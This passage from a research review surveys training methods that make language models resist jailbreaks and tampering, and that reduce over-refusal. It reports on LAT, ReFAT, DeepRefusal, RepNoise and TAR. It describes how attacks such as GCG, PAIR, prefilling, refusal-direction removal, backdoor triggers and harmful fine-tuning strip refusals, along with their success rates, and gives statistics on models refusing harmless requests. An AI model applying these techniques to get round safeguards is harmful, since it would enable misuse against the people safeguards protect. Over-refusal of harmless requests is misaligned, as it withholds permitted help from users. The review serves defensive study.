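In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly which layers to train. In two-dimensional plots of Llama-2-7B-Chat's hidden states, harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful formed separate groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The model might be losing the distinction, but the groups could still be separate in the many dimensions the plots omit. The states also came from the last token, where Zhao, Huang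 and colleagues found that prompts cluster by whether the model will refuse them, so the groups may overlap because the model is about to refuse both.

Chen and colleagues also looked at how training produces over-refusal. Refusals resemble one another, so the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up. For a harmless request that looks harmful, let $g_r$ be the gradient of the loss for refusing, $g_a$ that for answering, and $\bar g$ the average gradient from harmful examples. A small training step on the harmful examples changes the log-probability of refusing relative to answering by about

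$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_r - g_a) \cdot \bar g$$

If $\bar g$ is more similar to $g_r$ than to $g_a$, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless one. Chen and colleagues tested a slightly stricter condition, which held for 70% to 84% of such requests in three models. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.24 to 0.37, so this effect is probably one cause among several.

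Their method, GOAL, removes from $g_a$ the part that lies in the main directions of the harmful gradients. It also adds a contrastive loss that separates the two kinds of request at the last layer. To choose which layers to train, Chen and colleagues measured how much more similar prompts were within the harmful and harmless groups than between them. They selected the block of layers where this gap grew fastest, layers 12 to 22 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table compares this block with other choices and gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered, so higher is better:

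| Layers trained | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.00% | 26.48% | 76.00% | 72.03% |
| 13 | 78.67% | 53.43% | 78.67% | 71.24% |
| 1–11 | 82.67% | 61.94% | 90.00% | 79.95% |
| 14–24 | 84.00% | 62.41% | 85.33% | 80.47% |
| 23–32 | 80.89% | 55.95% | 81.33% | 74.93% |
| 12–22 | 95.11% | 76.99% | 97.00% | 90.24% |
| All | 95.56% | 76.99% | 97.33% | 88.92% |

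Training only layer 13, where the two groups looked most distinct, worked poorly, but it also adjusted far fewer parameters than training a block of 11 layers. Comparing layers 14–24 with layers 12–22 is fairer because the blocks are the same size. They share nine layers, and training layers 12 and 13 instead of 23 and 24 raised the share of answered requests by 10 to 15 points on these four tests. The layers where the distinction emerges therefore seem to matter, but mainly when trained together with the layers that use it.

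Training every layer worked about as well as training only the selected block, so changing the other layers did no apparent harm. The main benefit of selecting a block was having about a third as many parameters to train. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the model responded safely 96% or 97% of the time whether Chen and colleagues trained the early layers, the late layers, the selected block or all of them. The comparison of layer 13 with layers 14–24 covers only over-refusal, and a model can improve on that measure by refusing fewer requests of every kind, including harmful ones.

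The contrastive loss made a relatively small contribution. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same data and trained layers led the model to answer 66.04% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Adding only the contrastive loss raised this to 68.95%, adding only the gradient correction raised it to 71.95%, and adding both raised it to 76.99%. The training set included 50 prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, which helps explain why ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate so much from the original 26.48%.

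GOAL always computed its contrastive loss at the last layer, so these results concern which weights to change, not where to compute the loss. The same loss might work better at layer 13, where the two kinds of request are still easy to tell apart, or it might only reward a distinction the model already makes there.

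## Does disturbing the middle layers in training work better than supervising them?

Some training methods disturb a model's hidden states and still require it to refuse harmful requests. In the most informative experiment, such training cut the success rates of four attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 2% or less, but only when combined with training on partly harmful answers. No experiment has compared these methods with intermediate supervision on the same data, so which works better is unknown.

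### Rewarding a cue or taking it away

Intermediate supervision trains a layer to make a cue that a request is harmful available, which creates little pressure to learn other cues. The alternative is to apply the loss to the output and weaken the cue during training. The model can then lower its loss only by learning to use other evidence that the request is harmful.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can change the training signal. Suppose two internal signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, both equal $+1$ for harmful requests and $-1$ for harmless ones, and the model's score for refusing is $as_1 + bs_2$. The model already relies on the first signal, with $a = 5$ and $b = 0$. As in the earlier keyword example, the pressure to learn the second signal equals the average probability of the wrong answer, here 0.0067. If training removes $s_1$ from half the examples, the model can only guess on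 those, and the pressure becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.0067 = 0.253$$

which is about 38 times as strong. An attacker would then have to suppress both signals, which is the argument that disturbance builds redundancy.

But this loss doesn't require the second signal to represent harm, so it could be another shortcut. If the model learns no second signal, it can still lower its loss on harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind, so it is again important to check for over-refusal.

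Coalson and Hong (2026) point out in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that spreading refusal over several features isn't enough either. For redundancy, each feature must be able to trigger a refusal when the others fail. Earlier work had found several features involved in refusal, yet in four models they tested, removing the refusal direction alone made attacks succeed much more often. Six kinds of jailbreak also weakened that direction, by up to 83%.

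### Searching for the most damaging disturbance

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies adversarial training to hidden states. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model up to some layer and $g_\theta$ the rest. For a request $x_i$ with desired response $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

An inner search finds the small change $\delta_i$ to the hidden state that does the most damage, and the optimizer then updates the weights so that the model still gives the right response. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* to defend against kinds of attack absent from training. They argued that hidden states represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so one disturbance could stand in for many different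 prompts.

Their search was untargeted, meaning that it only pushed the model away from the desired response. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a specific harmful response $r$ to aim for, as well as a refusal $c$ to avoid:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log P(r \mid f_\theta(x) + \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid f_\theta(x) + \delta)\big)$$

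The model trains on the same loss with $r$ and $c$ exchanged. The disturbances applied only to the tokens of the prompt, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own size limit. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rates were:

| Training | Plain requests | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training | 0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
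| Refusal training with LAT | 0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3% with LAT. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. An untargeted version of LAT did much worse against prefilling and GCG attacks.

The LAT results in the table are weaker evidence about the middle layers than they appear, because the LAT model was also trained with disturbances to its token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. On Llama-2, embedding disturbances alone reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks to 3.0% and of GCG attacks to 1.9%, which left little room for LAT to improve.

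A test on backdoors isolates the effect of LAT better. A backdoor is a planted trigger phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five backdoored models using either DPO alone or DPO with LAT, without knowledge of the trigger. When the trigger was present, one model's average safety score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with DPO alone and to 2.78 with DPO and LAT. Adding LAT to DPO worked much better than DPO alone in all five models, which supports the claim that disturbing hidden states can protect against inputs missing from the training data.

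Later tests of LAT on Llama-3 had mixed results. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released LAT model reduced GCG's success rate from 27.1% to 9.1%, but PAIR's only from 29.9% to 20.7%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that CodeAttack still succeeded 49.2% of the time. Removing the refusal direction succeeded 91.0% of the time, almost as often as against the original model. This attack changes the model's states at every layer and token, whereas LAT had trained against only limited changes to the prompt's states at four layers.

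### LAT can concentrate refusal

If LAT built redundancy, removing one direction should do less damage. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the original, one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4, and one trained with disturbances to the embeddings.

They took the differences between the hidden states of paired harmful and harmless instructions and split them into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variance each explains. The first two components explained 49% and 5% of the variance in the original model, and 54% and about 20% in the LAT model. LAT therefore increased the second component's share, but it also concentrated the differences in the first two components, which together explained about 74% of the variance, up from 54%.

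Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction. The embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%. The last two figures have overlapping confidence intervals, so the test doesn't clearly show that LAT made the model worse, but it counts against the idea that LAT spread refusal across more directions.

The comparison also mixes the strength of the attack with the strength of the defense. The direction taken from the LAT model was the most effective one against all three models, so the LAT model faced a stronger attack than the others. When the original model's direction was used against both, the LAT model held up better than the original. LAT may have made refusal cleaner and stronger, which helps against familiar attacks but also gives an attacker with access to the weights a more precise target.

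### Removing the refusal direction during training

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) uses a fixed disturbance, removing the refusal direction, instead of searching for a damaging one. To justify this, Yu and colleagues analyzed successful jailbreaks from four attacks. All four attacks moved the hidden states roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and the jailbreaks mostly stopped working when the researchers restored that direction's usual strength.

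Let $H$ be the hidden states for a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$, and $H - R$ the same states without the refusal direction. For each harmful example, the loss is

$$-p \log P_\theta(y \mid x, H - R) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(y \mid x, H)$$

with $p = 0.5$, and an ordinary loss on helpful answers to harmless requests is added to it. Because training changes the refusal direction, Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward passes per training step, compared with 11 for LAT. The results on Llama-3 were:

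| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% | 65.9% |
| Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% | 65.0% |
| Embedding disturbances | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% | 65.0% |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% | 63.8% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% | 65.2% |

The refusal-trained and ReFAT models used the same data, so the comparison between them is fair. ReFAT did better against all three attacks without increasing over-refusal. The gains were similar on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, where GCG's success rate fell from over 60% to 16.6% and 11.6%. The comparison with LAT is weaker because Yu and colleagues used a released LAT model trained on different data. ReFAT's clearest advantage was also against the disturbance it was trained on. Its training data included 150 examples from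 XSTest, though the over-refusal test used other prompts from that set.

Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible disturbance. They found that changes along the direction, taken from the last few layers, did more damage than nearly all of 99 random changes. This is weak evidence, because a random vector barely overlaps with any direction that matters. An optimized search could still find a more damaging change.

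Another possible weakness is that ReFAT removes the direction only for harmful requests, so the model could learn to treat the missing component as a sign of harm. This is less likely to be the whole explanation for its refusals, because the model still refused when the test attack set the component to its average value for harmless requests instead of deleting it. Some attacks did succeed, including several GCG prompts that led the model to answer in Italian or in slang, whereas the refusal direction was defined using plain English instructions.

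### DeepRefusal

Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens. If $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the hidden state at layer $l$ and token $t$ becomes

$$h' = h - Q_l M_{l,t}\,\hat r \hat r^\top h$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. With $p = 0.5$, a given layer and token loses its refusal component a quarter of the time. The model also trains on refusals that follow the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal disturbs harmless examples too, so a missing component does not mark a request as harmful.

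The published ablations allow a comparison of each ingredient alone and both together on Llama-3:

| Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Refusal direction removed | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58.8% | 62.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With random removal | 5.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

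Training with random removal gave no protection against prefilling, so disturbing many layers does not by itself give a model token depth. It did protect against CodeAttack, which does not resemble the disturbance used in training, and this is the best evidence that the method teaches a model to resist more than one operation. GCG's success rate fell sharply only when the model had both kinds of training, perhaps because GCG suffixes both weaken the refusal signal and push the model toward a compliant opening.

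Disturbing the middle layers also increased over-refusal. On 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench, the refusal rate was 20.0% with harmful openings alone, 28.5% with $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% with $p = 1$. Protection required a fairly strong disturbance. In the same series of runs, removing the refusal direction succeeded 73.5% of the time at $p = 0.3$ but only 3.3% of the time at $p = 0.5$. The model may have trouble recognizing harm without its main cue and partly make up for this by refusing more. Both test sets also supplied training examples, so over-refusal could be worse on unfamiliar prompts. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94, although refusal training alone had already lowered it to 6.27.

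In the closest thing to a comparison between disturbing hidden states and supervising them, neither approach was consistently better. CodeAttack succeeded against Mistral 73.5% of the time with DeepRefusal and 15.4% with circuit breakers, but against Llama-3 it succeeded 0.2% of the time with DeepRefusal and 45.7% with circuit breakers. The comparison also doesn't show which approach better preserves a model's abilities. Xie and colleagues report a large drop in mathematics for Llama-3 with circuit breakers, but that model's mathematics and MMLU scores are identical to those listed for Mistral, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.

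DeepRefusal computes the refusal direction once, before training. A variant that recomputed it during training, as ReFAT does, failed 75.8% of the time when the attacker removed the refusal direction. Xie and colleagues found the recomputed directions unstable. Yu and colleagues had got good results from recomputing the direction in ReFAT, and nobody has explained the difference.

### Attacks aimed at the trained model

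Many of these tests are harder to pass than the transferred attacks on SafeBridge, because the attacker recomputed the refusal direction from the trained model. But recomputing does not always make the attack stronger. Against circuit breakers on Llama-3, the attack succeeded 1.2% of the time with the recomputed direction and 48.0% with the original model's direction. A low success rate may mean only that the attacker's method no longer finds a useful direction, much as gradient masking hinders a gradient-based search.

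Xie and colleagues partly addressed this by constructing the direction in five ways, including directions perpendicular to one another. None of the resulting attacks succeeded more than 1.3% of the time against DeepRefusal on Llama-3. This supports the redundancy argument, since training had removed only one direction. But all five attacks remove directions associated with refusal, which is the kind of attack DeepRefusal trains the model to resist.

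An adaptive attacker would instead search for any change to the prompt or hidden states that makes this particular model comply. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that attacks optimized to produce both harmful text and harmless-looking hidden states have repeatedly defeated defenses based on those states. None of the evaluations of LAT, ReFAT or DeepRefusal included such an attack, or a gradually escalating conversation like the ones that defeated circuit breakers.

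### Asking for the same hidden states with and without a jailbreak

Activation consistency training falls between the two families. The disturbance is a real jailbreak wrapped around a harmful request, and the loss is on the hidden states. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained the model to process the wrapped request as it had processed the plain one:

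$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\| h_{t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(x_{\text{plain}}) \right\|^2$$

Here $h^{0}$ is the original model's hidden state, which stays fixed. The average covers all layers but only the final tokens that both prompts share, because matching more tokens made training unstable. Each training pair consisted of a plain request that the model refused and a wrapped version that it answered.

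Irpan and colleagues compared this with an output-only version, which trains the model to give the wrapped request the same refusal it had given the plain one. ClearHarm is a set of harmful requests, here with jailbreaks applied, and the last column uses harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks:

| Model and training | ClearHarm attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, original | 71.3% | 93.3% |
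| Gemma 2 27B, hidden states | 13.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B, output | 3.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, hidden states | 56.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B, output | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hidden states | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output | 2.9% | 73.1% |

Output training stopped far more jailbreaks than hidden-state training in every model, but it caused more over-refusal. Using both losses on Gemini gave nearly the same results as the output loss alone, possibly because the hidden-state loss had a very small weight. The researchers had expected hidden-state training to work at least as well as output training, and said they were wrong.

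This is one of the closest comparisons between a loss on hidden states and a loss on the output, since both used the same pairs of prompts. But the two versions differed in more than where the loss was applied, because the output version trained on whole refusals and the hidden-state version trained only on the ends of prompts. The test also used a fixed set of jailbreaks, though some were new to the model.

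A related experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer, helps explain the result. During output training, the model became less sycophantic even though its hidden states for the two versions of a prompt moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to ignore a misleading cue without representing the two prompts alike.

### Extensions in 2026

Work from 2026 has mostly extended these methods instead of repeating the original experiments. Coalson and Hong object that ReFAT and DeepRefusal protect an existing mechanism against the loss of one direction. Their own method finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, trains the model to refuse without it, then finds the next and repeats. In round $k$, it removes every direction found so far:

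$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^\top h$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors that together span those directions. The loss stays on the output, and a penalty keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The average success rate of six jailbreaks was 1.6%, and the models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts. Further tests found several directions that could each sustain refusal, which is more direct evidence of redundancy than a low attack success rate. Over-refusal still has to be part of the comparison. Plain refusal training also brought the average on Llama-2-7B down to 2.2%, but that model answered only 30% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 72% originally.

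Some models may not have a single refusal direction to remove. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing the usual refusal direction from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reversed only 4% of refusals. Removing another candidate direction stopped 88% of them, but only by making the text incoherent. ReFAT and DeepRefusal would have no obvious direction to remove in such a model. Spreading refusal across several directions doesn't guarantee safety either. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) finds that refusal can be spread out this way and still fail when an attacker supplies the start of the response.

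Several papers try to improve LAT, which doesn't depend on a refusal direction. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that searching for disturbances that produce preset harmful responses yields disturbances that are too similar, and reports better robustness from a more varied search. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) finds that a more efficient form of LAT should avoid the very late layers, though it tested classifiers, not chat models. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies LAT to 66 personality statements with no harmful content and reports near-zero success rates for five jailbreak methods. If that result holds up, part of LAT's benefit may come from stabilizing a model's existing behavior rather than teaching it more about harm.

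Varied training data may also build redundancy into refusal without any intervention on the hidden states. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traces the concentration of refusal in a small OLMo-2 model to training data whose refusals repeatedly open with the same words. Varying the openings spread the changes from training over more directions and made refusal harder to remove. Methods that disturb the middle layers therefore need a baseline trained on varied refusals, because repetitive data may have caused some of the weakness they repair.

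## Does safety trained into the middle layers survive further training?

Applying safety losses to the middle layers has sometimes slowed the removal of safeguards by further training, but has rarely prevented it. Representation Noising, which applies losses at every layer, resisted attacks in its developers' tests, but some of the same attacks succeeded when repeated with new random seeds. Even training on harmless data can weaken refusals while a probe can still detect harmful requests from the hidden states. In tests on biology, removing dangerous material from the data before pretraining protected models for much longer than circuit breakers did.

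### Accidental and deliberate loss of safety

If safety training has only linked a few opening words to a cue, a little more training should undo that shortcut. Six gradient steps removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. Anyone with a model's weights can run such training, and a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. But a quick loss of refusals doesn't prove that the model had learned only a shortcut, because the harm signal can remain after it stops triggering refusals, as it did in Gemma.

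*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can lose its safety behavior. In accidental tampering, a developer adapts the model for a harmless purpose and weakens its refusals as a side effect. In malicious tampering, someone tries to remove the refusals and can choose the data, the settings and the length of training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats the first as an average-case problem and the second as a worst-case one. It compares a good claim of durability to a safe's rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

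### Noise at every layer

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to make harmful behavior hard to relearn by destroying the internal states that produce it. Their method, RepNoise, trains on harmful questions that each have a harmful answer and a safe one. Let $a_l$ be what the feed-forward block of layer $l$ adds to the hidden state. For a model with $N$ layers, the loss is

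$$L = L_{\text{safe}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{l} D(a_l, \text{noise}) - \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l} L_{\text{harmful}}(a_l)\right)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the safe answers. The second term pushes the states of harmful answers toward random noise by minimizing $D$, which measures how far they are from it. The third term decodes each layer's $a_l$ with the output head and makes the harmful answer less likely at that layer. The last two terms leave out the question, which the safe and harmful answers share. RepNoise therefore supervises every layer, while circuit breakers push states away from their original direction at only two layers. Neither method directly trains the model to recognize harm.

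Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on up to 10,000 harmful question–answer pairs from a dataset called BeaverTails. A classifier scored the model's later answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The undefended model scored 0.05 before the attacks. These are some of the scores afterwards:

| Defense | 1,000 pairs, low learning rate | 10,000 pairs, low learning rate | 10,000 pairs, high learning rate |
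|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Loss without the noise term | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

More refusal training gave no protection. RepNoise barely changed the model's general knowledge, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. But after RepNoise, the model fully answered only 71.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 88.1%, mostly because it gave more partial refusals.

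In these tests the defense had trained on the same examples as the attack. When Rosati and colleagues withheld whole categories of harm from the defense, such as violence or privacy, scores after attacks on those categories stayed at or below 0.14. But the protection did not carry over to another dataset. Fine-tuning on 100 questions from HEx-PHI brought the score to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions left it at 0.06. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defense lowered the score after the HEx-PHI attack from 0.74 to 0.01. Both datasets contain plainly harmful questions, so the defense seems to have learned features of its training data more than harm in general.

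RepNoise also did not help against accidental loss of safety. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, harmfulness on a five-point scale rose from 1.02 to 1.68 in the undefended model and from 1.16 to 2.13 in the model defended with RepNoise.

### Did depth make the difference?

Rosati and colleagues argue that RepNoise works to the extent that it removes harmful information from all layers. In their main test, they froze some layers while training the defense, then attacked the model. The defense failed completely when layers 0 to 10 were frozen, with scores of 0.72 or 0.73 after every attack. When layers 10 to 20 were frozen, it withstood the weakest attack but not the stronger ones. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference.

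RepNoise needs changes in the early and middle layers, and an ablation suggests that it also needs losses applied there. When its third loss term applied only to the model's output instead of to every layer, the score after the strongest attack rose from 0.12 to 0.65. RepNoise apparently gained a great deal from spreading its loss over several depths, unlike LoopDPO, which gained nothing.

Both results may depend heavily on chance, because Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise is very sensitive to the random seed. Depth can't explain why one attack reached 0.67 when only the last layer was frozen but 0.13 when the last dozen layers were.

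The evidence that information disappeared is weaker. Harmful answers became less likely when decoded from any layer, but the third term trains for this directly. Linear probes give a more independent check. In an earlier version of RepNoise, with a much larger $\beta$, probes were significantly less accurate at telling harmful text from harmless text than in the original model. In the version that resisted attacks best, their average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than in the original model. So the model could resist fine-tuning while keeping nearly all the information about harmfulness that the probes could read. It might still have lost details needed to write a harmful answer, which these probes don't measure.

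### The same attacks, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested the released RepNoise model with its developers' code and settings. They shuffled the examples, which the original attack had always presented in the same order, and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs made the model about as harmful as an undefended one. The published scores fell within the range of these runs, so they were accurate but did not represent the worst case. The attacks succeeded more consistently when a widely used training library replaced the custom code.

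They also re-tested TAR, a method that first pushes the hidden states of dangerous text toward random vectors, then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The re-test used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could aid weapons development. TAR had reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy to about 25%, the level of random guessing. They repeated three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long. For every attack, the best of five runs raised accuracy above 60%, close to its level before TAR.

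Qi, Wei and colleagues also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the first few training steps produced enormous gradients, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A steadier training schedule avoided this, and the attack then worked reliably. TAR's effect resembles gradient masking, except that it disrupted the attacker's training instead of the search for a prompt. TAR also had large side effects. Accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model answered 18.8% of HEx-PHI's harmful requests, up from 4.3%.

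Newer benchmarks test the worst case more systematically. In one, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models and tried 40 configurations for each combination. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its accuracy on a general-knowledge test, which excluded attacks that left a model harmful but useless. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. The 21 models included versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT, TAR and CRL, which adds a contrastive loss to circuit breaking.

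A loss on hidden states may help a little to preserve safety when an average user fine-tunes on harmless data. After such fine-tuning, CRL's average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious tampering, both models averaged 0.85. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the general-knowledge test was about 18% before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues found no method that both withstood the full set of attacks and left the model useful.

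The length of an attack matters as much as its settings. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept the attack fixed and trained for longer. They applied six defenses to four models and fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, making three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's. However, one defense kept harmfulness low on the Zephyr model throughout. Some attacks also damaged the model's abilities as they made it more harmful.

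Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to a limit they found in all 15 defenses they surveyed, including RepNoise. Each defense protects against some bounded change, such as a small disturbance or a short simulated attack, and enough training takes the model beyond that bound. They tested six defenses, but not RepNoise. Of those six, Vaccine is the closest to the methods that disturb the middle layers, because it trains refusals under disturbances to the hidden states.

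A safety score taken only at the end of fine-tuning doesn't show how long a defense lasted, which matters if an attacker has a limited budget. *TamperTest* therefore measures a model's safety throughout fine-tuning and summarizes the results in one number.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

Deliberate attacks remove refusals by training a model to give harmful answers, but fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken them. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, none of them harmful. The share of HEx-PHI requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

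Zhu and colleagues trained two probes at each layer on the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The first classified requests as harmful or harmless, and its accuracy stayed at about 98% after fine-tuning. The second predicted whether the model would refuse or fulfill a harmful request. Before fine-tuning, it was more accurate at some layers than always guessing the more common outcome, but afterwards it was no better at any layer. The researchers conclude that the models still recognized harm but no longer acted on it.

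The models' behavior is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the probe results are. After fine-tuning, the models often wrote out their reasoning before answering. In the 3B model, 41.7% of responses with such reasoning were harmful, compared with 1.9% of those without it. The figures for the 7B model were 39.2% and 4.2%. Two-thirds of the harmful responses with written reasoning explicitly mentioned a safety or ethical concern but still helped.

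The second probe fell to baseline even though the models still declined about three-quarters or more of the harmful requests, so its fall doesn't mean that they refused at random. The probe also had little room to beat the baseline. The original 3B model fulfilled only 26 of 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" was right about 91% of the time, and at the first layer where the probe beat the baseline, its accuracy was 92.3% against 91.7%. A model that reasons before it answers may also not have decided whether to refuse by the end of the prompt, in which case no probe could find the decision there. The first probe's harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so it may have relied partly on style, like the probes in *False Sense of Security*.

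### A penalty on the safety direction

To prevent the loss of refusals, Zhu and colleagues added a penalty at selected middle layers during the reasoning training. They first computed a safety direction $\hat s_l$ for each layer, the average difference between the original model's hidden states when a harmful request ends in a refusal and when it ends in compliance. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\left[(h_l - h^0_l)\cdot \hat s_l\right]^2$$

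where $h_l$ is the hidden state during training, $h^0_l$ is the original model's state for the same text and $M$ is the set of penalized layers. The penalty discourages movement along the safety direction and leaves the model free to change in every other direction. It needs no harmful examples during fine-tuning, because the researchers compute the direction beforehand.

To choose the layers, they looked for those where fine-tuning had changed the states of harmful requests more than those of harmless ones. This gave layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the 3B model and 15 to 19 of 28 in the 7B model. They then tried wider ranges, 19 to 32 and 15 to 23. The table gives the share of HEx-PHI requests that each model fulfilled:

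| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 25.3% |
| Reasoning, penalty on first choice of layers | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning, penalty on wider range | 10.0% | 19.3% |

In the 3B model, the first penalty stopped almost all movement along the safety direction in the penalized layers, but movement continued in later layers and the model remained unsafe. Controlling a signal at some layers therefore doesn't guarantee that later layers will use it as before. Penalizing the wider range of layers solved the problem in the 3B model but made safety worse in the 7B model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra layers in the 7B model mainly supported general abilities, and that restricting them pushed the change into deeper layers.

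The recovery also had different causes in the two models. The penalized 3B model reasoned in writing every time, but only 10% of its responses were harmful. The penalized 7B model reasoned in writing in only 18% of responses instead of 60%, and those responses were harmful as often as before. In that model, the penalty seems to have worked largely by blocking part of what the fine-tuning taught. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 31.3% with the penalty and 35.7% without it.

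The result is also limited because the researchers used the HEx-PHI prompts both to choose the layers and to measure the outcome, although scores on a separate test of safety knowledge also recovered. The same reasoning data did not make Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or Qwen2.5-14B more harmful, so there was nothing to repair in those models. The method also requires whoever does the fine-tuning to include the penalty. A careful developer can use it to prevent accidental loss of safety, but an attacker would leave it out.

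### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

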